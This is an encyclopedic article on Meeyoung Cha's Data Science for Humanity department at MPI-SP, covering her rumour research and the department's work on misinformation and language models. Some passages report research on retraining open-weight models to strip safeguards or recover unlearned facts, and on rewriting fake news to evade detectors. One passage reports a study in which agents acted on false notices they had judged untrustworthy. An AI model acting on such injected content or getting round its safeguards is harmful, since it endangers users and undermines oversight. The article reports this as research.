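# Meeyoung Cha's Data Science for Humanity department at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy

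## Cha's earlier research and her appointment in Bochum, 2008 to 2024

Meeyoung Cha is a South Korean computer scientist who studies how people behave online and how true and false information spreads among them. In December 2023 she became one of the directors of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP), which is in the German city of Bochum, and she leads its Data Science for Humanity department. Most of the institute works on cryptography and system security, but Cha's background is in computational social science, which uses large datasets and algorithms to study human behaviour and society. When MPI-SP announced her appointment, it said her research subjects included misinformation, health behaviour, AI safety and the mapping of poverty from satellite images. She had begun the poverty mapping in Korea.

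Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. Cha's work before Bochum mostly concerns misinformation, since tweet logs and surveys show what people saw and passed on but rarely why. Her department also studies two newer kinds of system. Language models learn from large amounts of text to produce and analyse language, and AI agents plan and take actions towards a goal with little human direction.

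The Max Planck Society, Germany's main organisation for basic research, appoints researchers as scientific directors to lead its departments. The society gets most of its money from the German federal and state governments, and it tends to build departments around people rather than topics. A director chooses the research questions, hires the staff and receives a standing budget, so the department's core work does not depend on repeatedly winning grants. The post normally lasts until retirement. In a 2024 profile in the society's magazine, Cha said that the Max Planck institutes and the Korean institute she came from, which was modelled on them, both offer the freedom to do risky, long-term basic research.

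### Followers and influence

Cha received her doctorate in computer science from the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) in 2008. Her dissertation dealt with television sent over the internet, where overloaded routes caused pictures to break up. The load on each route depended on where viewers lived and what they liked to watch, so she analysed the viewing habits of a quarter of a million subscribers and used the results to improve the routing. According to the Max Planck Society's curriculum vitae, she was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems from 2008 to 2010.

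There she studied who influences whom on Twitter. Marketing theory offered two rival answers. The older view held that a small minority of unusually persuasive people set trends for everyone else, so advertisers need only win over those few. The newer view was that a trend takes off when the public is ready for it, and almost anybody can start one. Neither side had much data, but *Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (Cha, Haddadi and colleagues, 2010), better known by its subtitle, *The Million Follower Fallacy*, covered nearly all of Twitter.

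In August 2009, with Twitter's permission, the team's crawler checked every user ID up to 80 million. It found 54,981,152 accounts in use, with almost 2 billion follow links between them and about 1.76 billion tweets. The researchers excluded private accounts, then users who had posted fewer than ten tweets or had no valid screen name, which left 6,189,636 users to rank.

They ranked each of them three times: by number of followers, by number of retweets (how often others forwarded their posts) and by number of mentions (how often others named them in a post). Followers give the size of an audience. Retweets indicate that the content seemed worth passing on, and mentions that the person draws others into conversation. To compare two rankings the team used Spearman's rank correlation,

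ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (N³ − N),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the positions of user i in the two lists and N is the number of users. A value of 1 means that the two lists have the same order, and a value near 0 means that a user's place in one list gives almost no information about their place in the other.

| Rankings compared | All users | Top 10% by followers | Top 1% by followers |
|---|---|---|---|
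| Followers and retweets | 0.549 | 0.122 | 0.109 |
| Followers and mentions | 0.638 | 0.286 | 0.309 |
| Retweets and mentions | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.605 |

Across all users, the rankings by followers, retweets and mentions seem to match fairly well. The team attributed this to ties at the bottom, where many people with hardly any followers also had no retweets or mentions. Among users with more followers, follower counts and retweets were barely correlated, while retweets and mentions remained correlated.

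Some of that drop occurs because the researchers kept only the top tenth by followers, which narrows the range of follower counts and so weakens their correlation with every other measure. I therefore think the names at the top of the lists are better evidence and worth looking at first.

The top-20 lists for followers, retweets and mentions had only two people in common, the actor Ashton Kutcher and the musician Puff Daddy. News outlets, politicians, athletes and film stars had the most followers. Services that collect and relay links, such as Mashable, drew the most retweets, and celebrities drew the most mentions.

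To explain why a large following predicts so little, the team cited an earlier essay, the source of the phrase "million follower fallacy", which argued that many people follow others out of politeness and do not read their posts. The essay's evidence was anecdotal, so this explanation is weaker than the finding itself. The data show that retweets and mentions have different causes. A web link appeared in 92% of retweets but fewer than 30% of mentions, which suggests that people retweet a post for its content and mention a user because of the name.

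For the paper, Cha and her co-authors picked out 13,219 users who had posted about all three of the big 2009 stories they examined: the Iranian election, swine flu and the death of Michael Jackson. Users who drew many retweets or mentions on one story tended to do so on the others, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.80 among those with more followers. This gives some support to the older theory of a persuasive minority, as long as that minority is not identified by follower count. The paper measures influence by visible reactions on Twitter, and a retweet does not show that anyone changed their mind.

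### Telling rumours from news

Cha joined the KAIST faculty in 2010 and shifted her research from the people who spread information to the information itself. In *Prominent Features of Rumor Propagation in Online Social Media* (2013), she and her doctoral student Sejeong Kwon, with Kyomin Jung, Wei Chen and Yajun Wang, looked for features that distinguish a rumour from other news without fact-checking. They studied millions of tweets about more than 100 events that had spread widely on Twitter, according to KAIST Breakthroughs' *How rumors spread in online social media* (2015).

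The most striking signal was in the timing. Ordinary news typically produced one large spike of tweets and then faded, whereas rumours kept flaring up again. To capture this the team adapted a model from epidemiology, in which people who have heard a story "infect" those who have not. Kwon, Cha and Jung (2017), in *Rumor Detection over Varying Time Windows*, set out the mathematics. In slightly simplified notation, the number of people who newly take up a story on day n + 1 is

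new(n + 1) = p(n + 1) × [ (β/N) × U(n) × Σ (new(t) + shock(t)) × (n + 1 − t)^(−1.5) + ε ].

U(n) is the number of people who have not yet taken up the story, N is the total number of people involved, β is the strength of infection and ε is a noise term. The sum runs over all days t since the story began. The factor with the exponent −1.5 makes each day's contribution fade with age, and p follows the regular rhythm of people's time online. An older model allowed only one outside shock, at the start. Kwon and her co-authors added a repeating shock, A × [1 + sin(2π(t + s)/P)], with strength A, period P and offset s. A new shock might come when a rumour reaches a new audience, or when a group decides to push it again. Fitting the model to a story's daily tweet counts gives values for these quantities, which a classifier can use.

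The structural signal was that rumours moved through users with fewer followers, and their networks contained many more singletons, people with no link to anyone else spreading the story. One likely explanation is that these people had picked it up outside Twitter, or that their own followers ignored it. The linguistic signal was that people passing on a rumour used more negation and speculation, so the software is partly detecting their doubt. In the later paper's examples, someone reports a celebrity's death and adds that they will not believe it until the BBC does.

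The 2013 classifiers reached precision and recall between 87% and 92% when they used all three kinds of signal. Precision is the share of items flagged as rumours that are rumours, and recall is the share of all rumours that the classifier flags. The literature review in *Towards Understanding the Information Ecosystem Through the Lens of Multiple Web Communities* (2019) lists the methods as decision trees, random forests and support vector machines, all standard ways of sorting items into classes.

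A platform that wants to slow a rumour has to act in the first days. The 2017 study tested how early each signal appears, on its own sample of 60 rumours and 51 other events. It scored each signal by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The timing signal, the most distinctive discovery of 2013, scored 0.88 after 56 days but was of little use in the first days, because a repeating pattern needs time to repeat. The network signals at first did about as well as guessing. Wording scored between 0.80 and 0.86 at every stage, and user characteristics scored 0.76 after three days.

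A second reservation is that the classifier may partly be learning to tell gossip from headline news. For the 2017 sample, the researchers took rumours from two websites that collect them and the other events from major news outlets. They also noted that a leak which later proves true can look like a rumour while it circulates, though they did not count it as one. The signals seem to me reasonable for finding claims that nobody has yet confirmed, but not for deciding whether a claim is false.

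### Facts Before Rumors

Cha spent 2015 and 2016 as a visiting professor at Facebook. In 2019 she became a chief investigator, the head of an independent research group, at the Institute for Basic Science (IBS) in South Korea, while keeping her professorship at KAIST. IBS assigned her group to detect fake news and reduce its spread, and the group soon had an opportunity to work on reducing the spread during the pandemic.

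In early 2020 the IBS Data Science Group noticed that COVID-19 rumours that had already spread in China and South Korea were appearing in countries where the disease was only just arriving. The group gathered more than 200 rumours that fact-checkers had already examined, grouped similar ones together and dropped the conspiracy theories, political rumours and celebrity news. It kept 15 claims about health practices, turned the corrections into infographics, translated them into various languages and put them online to reach people before the false claims did. KAIST and Ewha Womans University in Seoul took part.

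The usual measure of the campaign's success is its reach. According to a speaker biography from the World Health Summit, its infographics spread across 150 countries. The campaign's own website, the Institute for Basic Science's *Facts Before Rumors*, lists more than 50,000 participants by November 2020, which would average a little over 300 per country. That number is uncertain because *Misinformation, believability, and vaccine acceptance over 40 countries* (Singh, Lima and colleagues, 2022), a paper by members of the campaign team, gives "over 50,000" both for the people the campaign informed and for the people the team's survey reached. The two figures may be the same count.

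There is much less evidence of an effect on what people believed. The team's two surveys provide better evidence that corrections were needed than that they worked. For *Prevalence of Misinformation and Factchecks on the COVID-19 Pandemic in 35 Countries*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2021) questioned 1,257 people between early April and mid-May 2020 about 11 false claims, such as that garlic prevents infection. People in poorer countries had seen more of the claims (the correlation with national income per head was −0.72), and corrections had spread less widely than the claims. But more than 82% of respondents had already seen, at least in part, the claim that the virus spreads only in cold, dry weather, so any head start on that rumour was short or already gone.

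The second survey, which the team ran through Facebook advertisements in June and July 2020, drew about 18,400 complete responses from 40 countries. Fewer than half of the people who had seen a rumour had also seen a correction. Singh and his co-authors estimated that people who had seen more rumours tended to find them more believable, with a coefficient of 0.098. Those who had seen more fact-checks tended to find the rumours less believable, but the researchers called this link weak (−0.010). Fact-checks about vaccines had a somewhat clearer link with willingness to get vaccinated (0.032).

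These are correlations, and people who notice official corrections may differ from others in ways such as their trust in health authorities. The survey question covered corrections from any official source, so the answers cannot isolate the effect of Cha's infographics. It also did not record whether people saw the correction before the rumour, as the campaign intended. A proper test would have sent the infographics to some randomly chosen places or people and not to others, then compared what both groups believed once the rumour arrived. Cha told the Max Planck magazine that her team had spread fact-checks before the falsehoods arrived. This may be true of many claims in many countries, but the two surveys do not show that it left people better protected.

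### The appointment

Sources give four dates for Cha's move to Bochum because they refer to different events. Her affiliation with MPI-SP as a director began in December 2023. The Institute for Basic Science announced the appointment in Korea in January 2024, on the 9th according to Knews LA and on the 10th according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Korean Appointed as Director of Germany's Max Planck Institute*. She moved to Germany in spring 2024, and both Korean reports said she would take up her duties and start leading the research group that June. In the magazine profile from late 2024, she said her team was still relocating. In December 2026, the department is thus three years old counting from her affiliation and about two and a half counting from June 2024. Her official curriculum vitae also lists joint positions at KAIST and IBS in Korea.

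Cha was reported to be the first South Korean national to become a director in the Max Planck Society, which has about 85 institutes and some 300 directors. Korean headlines called her the first Korean director of "the Max Planck Institute", but no single institute has that name. Knews LA names an earlier director of Korean origin, Kang Sara, a professor at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology who was appointed a director at the society's climate research institute in August 2023.

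## The department's mission and its place in a security institute, 2023 to 2026

Cha's department started with a broad brief. When MPI-SP announced her appointment, it said the group would combine computer science with the social sciences and use large datasets to study social information and how people interact with machines. It named security, health, transparency and inclusion as areas for new methods. It mentioned "AI safety" once, among the research topics, without explaining the term.

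By late 2024, Cha had a more definite plan for social media research. In a profile in the Max Planck Society's magazine, she said she wanted to work with the society's social science and neuroscience institutes on how the brain processes social media posts. She argued that if researchers understood why people react to certain content, they could do more about false news, hate speech and damage to mental health.

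In October 2025 Cha told ACM (2025), the international association of computer scientists, that her group now studied how digital technologies shape behaviour, public debate and trust. It focused on misinformation, privacy and algorithmic bias, in which software systematically treats some groups of people worse than others. She said its newer topics included harm caused by machines, persuasion by AI, and unlearning in transformer networks, the design behind current language models. Unlearning removes the influence of chosen data or knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

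All three statements mention misinformation. Privacy was new as a research subject in 2025, as was most of the detail about AI. In the appointment notice, Cha had described AI mainly as a tool for detecting fake news, tax fraud or poverty in large amounts of text and images. By 2025 she also treated it as a source of harm, and had replaced the vague "AI safety" with problems that a research group could work on. Her 2025 description of the group's goals doesn't mention health or satellite mapping, but a short interview answer is weak evidence that she had dropped either.

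She also told ACM that false information now causes harm before detection systems can respond, so the group concentrates on the social and psychological forces behind its spread. This is a change of emphasis for Cha, who helped build rumour classifiers, but it fits her team's finding that those classifiers were weak in a rumour's first days. The group works with non-governmental organisations, which Cha did not name. She tries to recruit from geography, neuroscience, journalism, economics and physics as well as computer science.

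### An institute with six departments

The Max Planck Society's Senate voted in November 2018 to set up MPI-SP, and the Joint Science Conference, where Germany's federal and state governments decide on shared research funding, agreed in May 2019, according to the Max Planck Society's *Two elite researchers for IT security and data protection* (2019). The institute dates its founding to May 2019, but the Max Planck Society's *Sicherheit und Privatsphäre im digitalen Raum schützen* (2026), part of a report on publicly funded research, gives 2018.

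The founding directors were Gilles Barthe, from a research institute in Madrid, and Christof Paar, from Ruhr University Bochum. The society then added departments gradually and completed the last of the six in 2025, the year Carmela Troncoso arrived from Lausanne.

| Department | Director | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Principles of Security and Privacy | Gilles Barthe | Mathematical proofs that programs and cryptographic methods are secure |
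| Embedded Security | Christof Paar | Security of chips and devices, including hidden changes to hardware |
| Cryptographic Engineering | Peter Schwabe | Cryptography that should withstand quantum computers |
| System Security | Thorsten Holz | Finding and limiting vulnerabilities in complex systems |
| SPRING (Security and Privacy Engineering) | Carmela Troncoso | Systems that protect personal data, and audits of existing tools |
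| Data Science for Humanity | Meeyoung Cha | Social information and human-machine interaction |

The Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy (MPI-SP)* describes the institute's mission as designing, building and analysing security and privacy technologies "from foundations through systems to society". Barthe, Paar, Schwabe and Holz mostly cover foundations and systems. Schwabe's work has gone furthest into everyday use. The US standards agency NIST selected three of the methods he developed at the institute, according to *Shaping Tomorrow's Cybersecurity* by CASA (Cyber Security in the Age of Large-Scale Adversaries), a research cluster based at Ruhr University Bochum.

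Cha and Troncoso work nearer the "society" end, as do some of the smaller groups listed in the Max Planck Society's *Security and Privacy* directory. Asia Biega's group studies how computing systems influence their users, Yixin Zou's helps people at particular risk stay safe online, and Abraham Mhaidli's tries to anticipate the harms of new technologies. MPI-SP's *Institute Mission* explicitly includes social science, economics and law.

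Cha also has ties outside the security field. She belongs to the Max Planck Society's Human Sciences Section, which covers the humanities and social sciences. The society also lists her department in its *Social Computing and Computational Social Science* directory, alongside groups at its institutes for software systems and intelligent systems. Some of the people whose subjects are closest to hers therefore work in other cities.

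Her local ties are mostly to security and AI researchers. She is an adjunct professor in the computer science faculty at Ruhr University Bochum and belongs to CASA's "Usability" research area, according to the university's *Meeyoung Cha appointed APL Professor*. The university says her group also aims to design fair, accountable and explainable AI. She is also an associated principal investigator for trustworthy AI at the Lamarr Institute, a German AI research centre, according to its *Meeyoung Cha* page. MPI-SP has had its offices on the university campus. In 2024 the state science ministry expected a new building for about 350 staff to be ready in 2027 (MKW NRW, 2024).

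### A stolen database and a planted rumour

Security researchers usually begin with a threat model, which sets out what they want to protect, who might attack it, how, and what defences are in place. The table applies one to two imagined attacks on a hospital. In one, a thief steals its patient database, and in the other, a hostile group spreads a rumour that its vaccine has killed patients.

| | Stolen database | Planted rumour |
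|---|---|---|
| Asset | Records that only certain staff may read | People's ability to find out whether the vaccine is safe |
| Attacker | A thief who can copy the file but has no key | A group that runs many accounts under invented names |
| Method | Copy the file and try to decrypt it | Post the claim and repeat it in replies to real users |
| Defence | Encryption, with the key stored elsewhere | Detection software, removal of accounts, corrections |
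| Sign of failure | The thief can read a record | People believe the claim or avoid the vaccine |

Much of the security approach carries over. In both cases attackers adapt, and it helps to ask what they can see, do and afford. For example, Cha said in the Max Planck Society's *Data science creates facts* that people who post hate speech now mix emojis with letters or misspell words on purpose, which makes the posts harder to detect. Her team responded with a method that should be harder to circumvent.

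It is harder to decide what counts as an attack when the threat is a rumour than when it is data theft. A hospital decides who may read its database, so copying a file without permission is an attack, whatever the thief's motive or the file's contents. But anyone may post about a vaccine. A hostile group and a frightened parent can publish the same sentence, which may turn out to be true, and only the group is attacking anyone. Nobody has similar authority over what the public may believe, so a defender has to settle disputed questions of truth and intent before calling a rumour an attack.

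Encryption also has an exact test of success. In a standard version, the attacker picks two messages of equal length, receives one of them in encrypted form and guesses which it is. A coin flip decides which message the attacker receives, so blind guessing succeeds half the time. The attacker's advantage is

advantage = | Pr(correct guess) − 1/2 |,

and the encryption counts as secure if this stays negligibly small for every attacker with realistic computing power. Cryptographers typically prove it by showing that anyone who did better could also solve a mathematical problem that they believe to be out of reach. Rumours have no equivalent. The attacker succeeds when people change their minds or skip a vaccination, and no assumption about human judgement is firm enough to carry a proof.

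The lack of a proof is probably the smaller difficulty. A proof about encryption does not cover a stolen key or a bribed employee, and researchers who look for flaws in real systems can rarely guarantee that they have found them all. Cha's work can be empirical in the same way. The unclear line between attack and speech is harder to deal with. The closest work in another MPI-SP department avoids this problem by looking for fake accounts instead of false claims.

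### Propaganda accounts on Telegram

*Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram* (Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues, 2025) describes propaganda as an emerging cybersecurity threat. Klim Kireev and Troncoso are at MPI-SP, and their co-author Rebekah Overdorf is at Ruhr University Bochum. Nobody from Cha's department took part. The team gathered its data in 2023, before Troncoso became a director.

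Telegram is a messaging service and a main source of news in Russia and Ukraine. The people who run a channel moderate it themselves. The team studied 13 channels, most of them about politics or news. The press release, CASA's *First Propaganda Detection Mechanism for Telegram*, gives the size of the dataset as 13.7 million comments, while the paper gives it as 17.3 million labelled messages. Both give the share of propaganda as 1.8%, but this figure comes from a smaller set of about 4.4 million messages that the team recorded live between mid-August and mid-October 2023 to catch posts before moderators deleted them.

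Two of the researchers first read through a lightly moderated channel to find the accounts. They labelled an account as propaganda only if it had a username typical of such accounts, such as a meaningless string that sounds like a word, and its replies had no real connection to the messages above them. These accounts also posted the same long texts word for word, which ordinary users rarely do. So the team searched the other channels for those texts, checked the matches by hand, added the new accounts' texts to the search, and repeated this until they found no more accounts. They found 6,250 accounts, which had sent about 78,000 messages. Real users replied to these accounts about as often as to each other (0.42 replies per message, compared with 0.43).

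This procedure does not check whether a message is true. Because the researchers defined the attack as coordinated pretence, the security model fits quite well. The definition also applies to either side of a war. Most of the accounts were pro-Russian, but some of the detector's apparent mistakes turned out to be accounts in a separate, smaller pro-Ukrainian network. However, the method leaves out people who spread a false story sincerely, such as a frightened parent, and they matter a great deal in Cha's research on misinformation.

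The detector turns a user's message and the reply to it into numbers that represent their content, and a small neural network classifies the pair. In one case, a user asked what Putin's birthday had to do with anything, and a propaganda account replied with birthday wishes for Putin. The detector caught the mismatch, but a version given only the reply missed it. The team trained the detector on the first month of live data and tested it on the second. Its main accuracy figure was 97.6%, but accuracy fell to 93.0% on topics that were new in the second month and to 88.8% on the pro-Ukrainian network.

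Kireev and colleagues report that the detector scored 11.6 percentage points higher than human moderators, but the two scores are only roughly comparable. The moderators' score is the share of propaganda they deleted in three strict channels. The detector's score also counts the ordinary messages it left alone, and half of the messages in its test were propaganda.

Propaganda is much rarer in a real channel. Suppose the detector is wrong 2.4% of the time on both propaganda and ordinary messages. Out of 10,000 messages, 180 of them propaganda, it would catch about 176 and also flag about 236 ordinary ones, so more than half of the flagged messages would come from real users. The detector works on replies, where propaganda is more common than in messages overall, so the actual share of false flags may be lower. A moderator would still be wise to check flagged messages before deleting them.

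Troncoso has voiced a similar worry, saying in the Max Planck Society's 2026 report that automated moderation could silence marginal groups. The society adds that a filter might remove the victims of bullying along with the bullies. It says the researchers guard against this by examining the whole network behind suspicious messages. They did so when they labelled their data, but the detector processes one pair of messages at a time because Telegram does not show moderators how accounts are connected.

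### Behavioural data and privacy

Tracing a network requires records of many people's behaviour. Cha has repeatedly worked with platforms that release data on who communicates with whom, the Max Planck Society reported, while several of her colleagues in Bochum develop ways to prevent others from obtaining such data. The department's stated aims now include protecting privacy. It focuses on "robust and privacy-preserving methods" for analysing large-scale behavioural data, according to *Meeyoung Cha*, a biography for the electronic government conference ICEGOV.

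Two lines of work at MPI-SP show what that could involve. Biega has written with Michèle Finck about data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should collect no more personal data than a stated purpose requires. The rule is awkward for exploratory research because someone studying rumours may not know beforehand which links between people will matter.

Tamalika Mukherjee, another group leader, works on differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they barely depend on any one person's data. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set of possible results S, a method M must satisfy

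Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

where a smaller ε means stronger protection. A researcher could use this to publish how fast a rumour spread without exposing the people who passed it on. It would be little use for naming the accounts behind the rumour, because a method that hides each person's contribution cannot also single people out.

The Telegram team avoided the hardest questions by using only public data, and it promised to delete any user's data on request. European Union proposals to scan private communications for child sexual abuse material do raise those questions. By 1 December 2026, 594 scientists and experts had signed an open letter against the proposals, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), which lists Holz and Troncoso among its press contacts. The signatories argue that error rates of even a few percent would expose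 intimate information about millions of innocent people, and that less democratic governments could use the same scanning to find memes that criticise them.

They do not discuss misinformation, but their arguments would apply at least as strongly to software that searched private chats for rumours, because people disagree far more about which claims are false than about what counts as child abuse material. Cha's department will therefore probably have to rely on public posts, volunteers and whatever data the platforms agree to share, and rumours in encrypted chats will remain hard to study.

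### Well-being as a goal for platforms

Cha depends on the platforms for data but wants to change their purpose. She told the Max Planck Society that the companies want more advertising money and that, ultimately, "we should force the platforms" to optimise for human well-being instead.

A typical social media feed ranks posts by the predicted chance that a user will click, reply or keep watching. In the magazine profile, Cha said that platforms currently design their algorithms to hold users for as long as possible and maximise profit. She was sure platforms could equally well optimise them to show people things that enrich their lives, and said her group in Bochum would study how.

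One objection is that someone would have to define well-being. News about a war leaves many readers sadder but better informed, and people will disagree about whether a good feed should show more or less of it. The company or government that chose the definition would gain influence over what millions of people see. Cha does not define well-being in her remarks. In her defence, platforms already choose a goal for their users, and time spent on the site is no more neutral a goal than well-being.

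Measurement is the more practical problem. A platform can record a click immediately, but changes in someone's mental health may take months to appear and have many other causes. A platform could give randomly chosen users a different feed and survey everyone later, but it would need to do this for long periods and trust what people reported about themselves. Biega's research topics include ways to measure how such systems affect beliefs, behaviour and well-being, so her group at the institute also regards this as unfinished work. Cha's plan to study how the brain responds to posts might help. Brain data could show that a post upsets people, but not whether they would have been better off without it. In 2026 the Max Planck Society reported that Cha was working with colleagues at MPI-SP and at the society's social science and neuroscience institutes on algorithms that serve the common good.

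Cha used the word "force" without saying who would do the forcing. Troncoso makes part of the case for compulsion when she says that looking after "digital hygiene" is not the business model of large technology companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms to assess risks including serious harm to users' mental well-being, but it lets them choose what their feeds optimise. A regulator who wanted to prescribe well-being as the goal would need a measure of it that could survive a court challenge, and there is no sign of one yet.

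## Research on language models, false information and AI-driven persuasion, 2024 to 2026

The department has made more progress on language models than on feeds that serve well-being. Its best-documented study is about unlearning, one of the new topics Cha named in 2025. A model trained on web text can memorise people's private details, and its developer cannot delete them the way one deletes a row from a database, because they are not stored in a single place in the model.

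### Erasing a fact or hiding it

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual unlearning methods remove a fact from a model or only stop the model from giving it. Four of the six authors, including Cha, list MPI-SP as an affiliation. The first author, Nakyeong Yang of Seoul National University, did the work at MPI-SP.

Unlearning methods start from a "forget set" of questions whose answers the model should lose and a "retain set" whose answers it should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse, so that the correct answers in the forget set become less likely. To see what this does inside the model, the team measured how much each neuron (here, a single number in the model's internal representation) contributes to an answer:

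A = h × ∂P(y|x)/∂h,

where h is the neuron's value and P(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. A positive A means that the neuron pushes the model towards the answer, and a negative A means that it pushes the model away.

Suppose one neuron contributes +5 to an answer. An unlearning method could reduce that to 0, or leave the neuron alone and build up another that contributes −5. Both changes stop the model from giving the answer, but the second leaves the fact in the model, and later training that disturbs the suppressing neuron can bring the answer back. When the researchers compared models before and after unlearning, they mostly found the second pattern, with negative contributions having grown more than positive ones had shrunk.

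Their own method, SSIUU, adds a penalty to an existing unlearning method. At each training step it minimises

unlearning loss + λ × Σ ‖A(previous step) − A(current step)‖,

where the sum covers the neurons with negative contributions and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Building up suppressors becomes costly, so the training has to weaken the neurons that carry the fact.

The team tested this on two small models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, each with three billion parameters. After unlearning facts about celebrities, the models scored zero when tested on those facts. The researchers then retrained the models in two ways, a hostile one using a tenth of the forgotten facts and a harmless one using 1,000 examples from a general instruction-following dataset. The table gives the share of forgotten answers that came back. For the hostile retraining, it counts only the facts that were not used.

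| Unlearning method | Llama, hostile | Llama, harmless | Qwen, hostile | Qwen, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 52.6% | 63.6% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | 23.3% | 18.2% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 13.0% |

The fairest comparison for SSIUU is gradient difference, which also trains on the retain set, because SSIUU is the same method with a penalty added. The penalty reduced recovery of the forgotten facts in every column, and the Llama model also kept slightly more of the knowledge it was supposed to keep (84.7% against 81.0%). SSIUU's lead over NPO, which trains the model to avoid the old answers, is much smaller on Llama. When the hostile retraining used 30% of the forgotten facts, the Qwen model treated with SSIUU got 29.4% of the others right. Some of those answers may be guesses, but the paper's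 phrase "reliably erases" looks too strong.

These retraining results are better evidence than the neuron measurements, because SSIUU directly restrains the quantity those measurements record. It is less clear how well the results apply to private data. A celebrity's nationality appears many times in a model's training data, while a stranger's address may appear only once. The team also used a dataset of invented authors, but it had to train the models on those facts first.

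Retraining threatens safety as well as privacy, because anyone can download an open-weight model and train away its safeguards. *SGT* (Shin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Cha co-authored, trains such a model to keep its internal features close to those that accompany safe answers. After this training, attackers needed substantially more data to remove the model's safeguards.

Cha told ACM in 2025 that her recent work also covered AI-written text and factuality. One factuality problem arises when a document contradicts what a model learned in training. Models tend to rely on their training for facts they are confident about and on the document for less familiar ones. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, trained models on artificial texts to find out what causes this pattern. It appeared only when the texts had three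 features that developers usually regard as flaws: repetition within a document, a moderate amount of inconsistency, and some facts that occur far more often than others. Removing all three from training data might make a model worse at choosing between what it learned in training and what a document says.

### False news in a borrowed style

Wording was the most useful early signal in Cha's rumour research, and language models have made wording easy to change. Cha told the Max Planck Society that an attacker could have a model paraphrase a message to add a little anger or joy, depending on the reader's mood. She called doing this repeatedly over long periods for political ends "cognitive warfare".

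Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, tried to make detectors less dependent on style. Cha is the only author with an MPI-SP affiliation, so this is largely Korean work that overlapped with her move. The method, AdStyle, trains a detector in rounds:

1. A language model receives earlier rewriting instructions, such as "use an objective and professional tone", with a score for each, and proposes new ones.
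2. The software applies each instruction to a sample of articles and measures how badly the detector does on them.
3. It selects instructions that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another.
4. It rewrites the whole training set with the selected instructions and trains the detector on the originals and the rewrites together.

The score in the second step is |0.5 − AUC|. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a random false article as more suspicious than a random true one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so a score near zero means the disguise is effective.

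The researchers used three collections: 774 articles on political claims, 7,916 on celebrities and 8,418 social media posts about COVID-19. To test detectors, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite items in the style of CNN, *The New York Times*, *The Sun* and the *National Enquirer*. On the rewritten political articles, an ordinary detector reached an AUC of only 0.61 when trained on a tenth of the political data, and 0.85 when trained on all of it. AdStyle outperformed every text-based detector it was compared with, on both rewritten and original articles.

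In *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, Song, Hong and colleagues (2024) studied 6,254,261 pairs of messages from the chat service SimSimi. To handle deliberate misspellings, they trained a detector with random parts of the text masked. Cha probably had this method in mind when she spoke of hate speech that people misspell on purpose.

The attack in the AdStyle test now looks mild, because it used a model several generations old and four fixed styles that nobody had tuned to the detector. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey later research in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* and report that attackers can repeatedly rewrite a claim using feedback from fact-checking systems. Attackers can also leave the article unchanged and fake its comments, its pattern of shares, or the documents that fact-checking software retrieves as evidence. Software that reads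 only the article would miss these fakes, even if it is robust to changes of style.

### Assigned identities and persuadable agents

Users can also give a language model a persona. In *Persona Setting Pitfall*, Dong, Chin and colleagues (2024) used prompts to assign the model a social identity, then compared its attitude to its own group ("we") with its attitude to the other group ("they"). Earlier research had mostly looked for favouritism towards the model's own group, but Dong and colleagues found that hostility towards the other group was just as strong.

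The models were initially biased towards liberals and against conservatives, and the team reduced this bias by assigning the models a conservative identity. The result also held for gender. Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2026) published the study as *I Am Not Them*. The remedy seems to set one bias against another, so it could overshoot in a model that starts out neutral. Other researchers have since found a similar pattern in Chinese. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2025) covered 240 social groups and found more positive text after "we" than after "they", although instruction tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, often weakened the effect.

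Cha and Muhammad Bilal Zafar supervise Wenchao Dong, a doctoral student at MPI-SP. Dong's website lists research on how AI systems persuade people who delegate decisions to them, and on whether other AI systems can persuade those systems. Cha told ACM that increasingly persuasive and autonomous agents raise questions about influence, trust and human agency that researchers must address now.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, including Cha and Dong, 2026) compared language models' moral judgements with their decisions about whether to report a crime. The study varied the severity of the crime and how close the offender was to the person deciding. The models predicted that people would shift towards loyalty when the offender was close to them, but the models' own decisions still favoured fairness, in line with what they had judged morally right.

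That consistency may not hold once a model can act. In *Beyond Belief*, a study from outside the department, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated tools and 196 false notices about payments, passwords and schedules. Even when a model had rated a notice untrustworthy, it carried out the harmful action in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. A user had asked for the action, so in some of these cases the model was probably following instructions rather than trusting the notice. A simple warning cut harmful actions by Gemini 3.6 Flash from 29% to 7%, but also cut its completion of legitimate tasks from 89% to 48%.

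### Malicious AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) considered what might happen if one operator ran many AI agents together. The paper appeared as a preprint in June 2025 and later in *Science*. Its argument is based on other people's studies, and it reports no new experiment.

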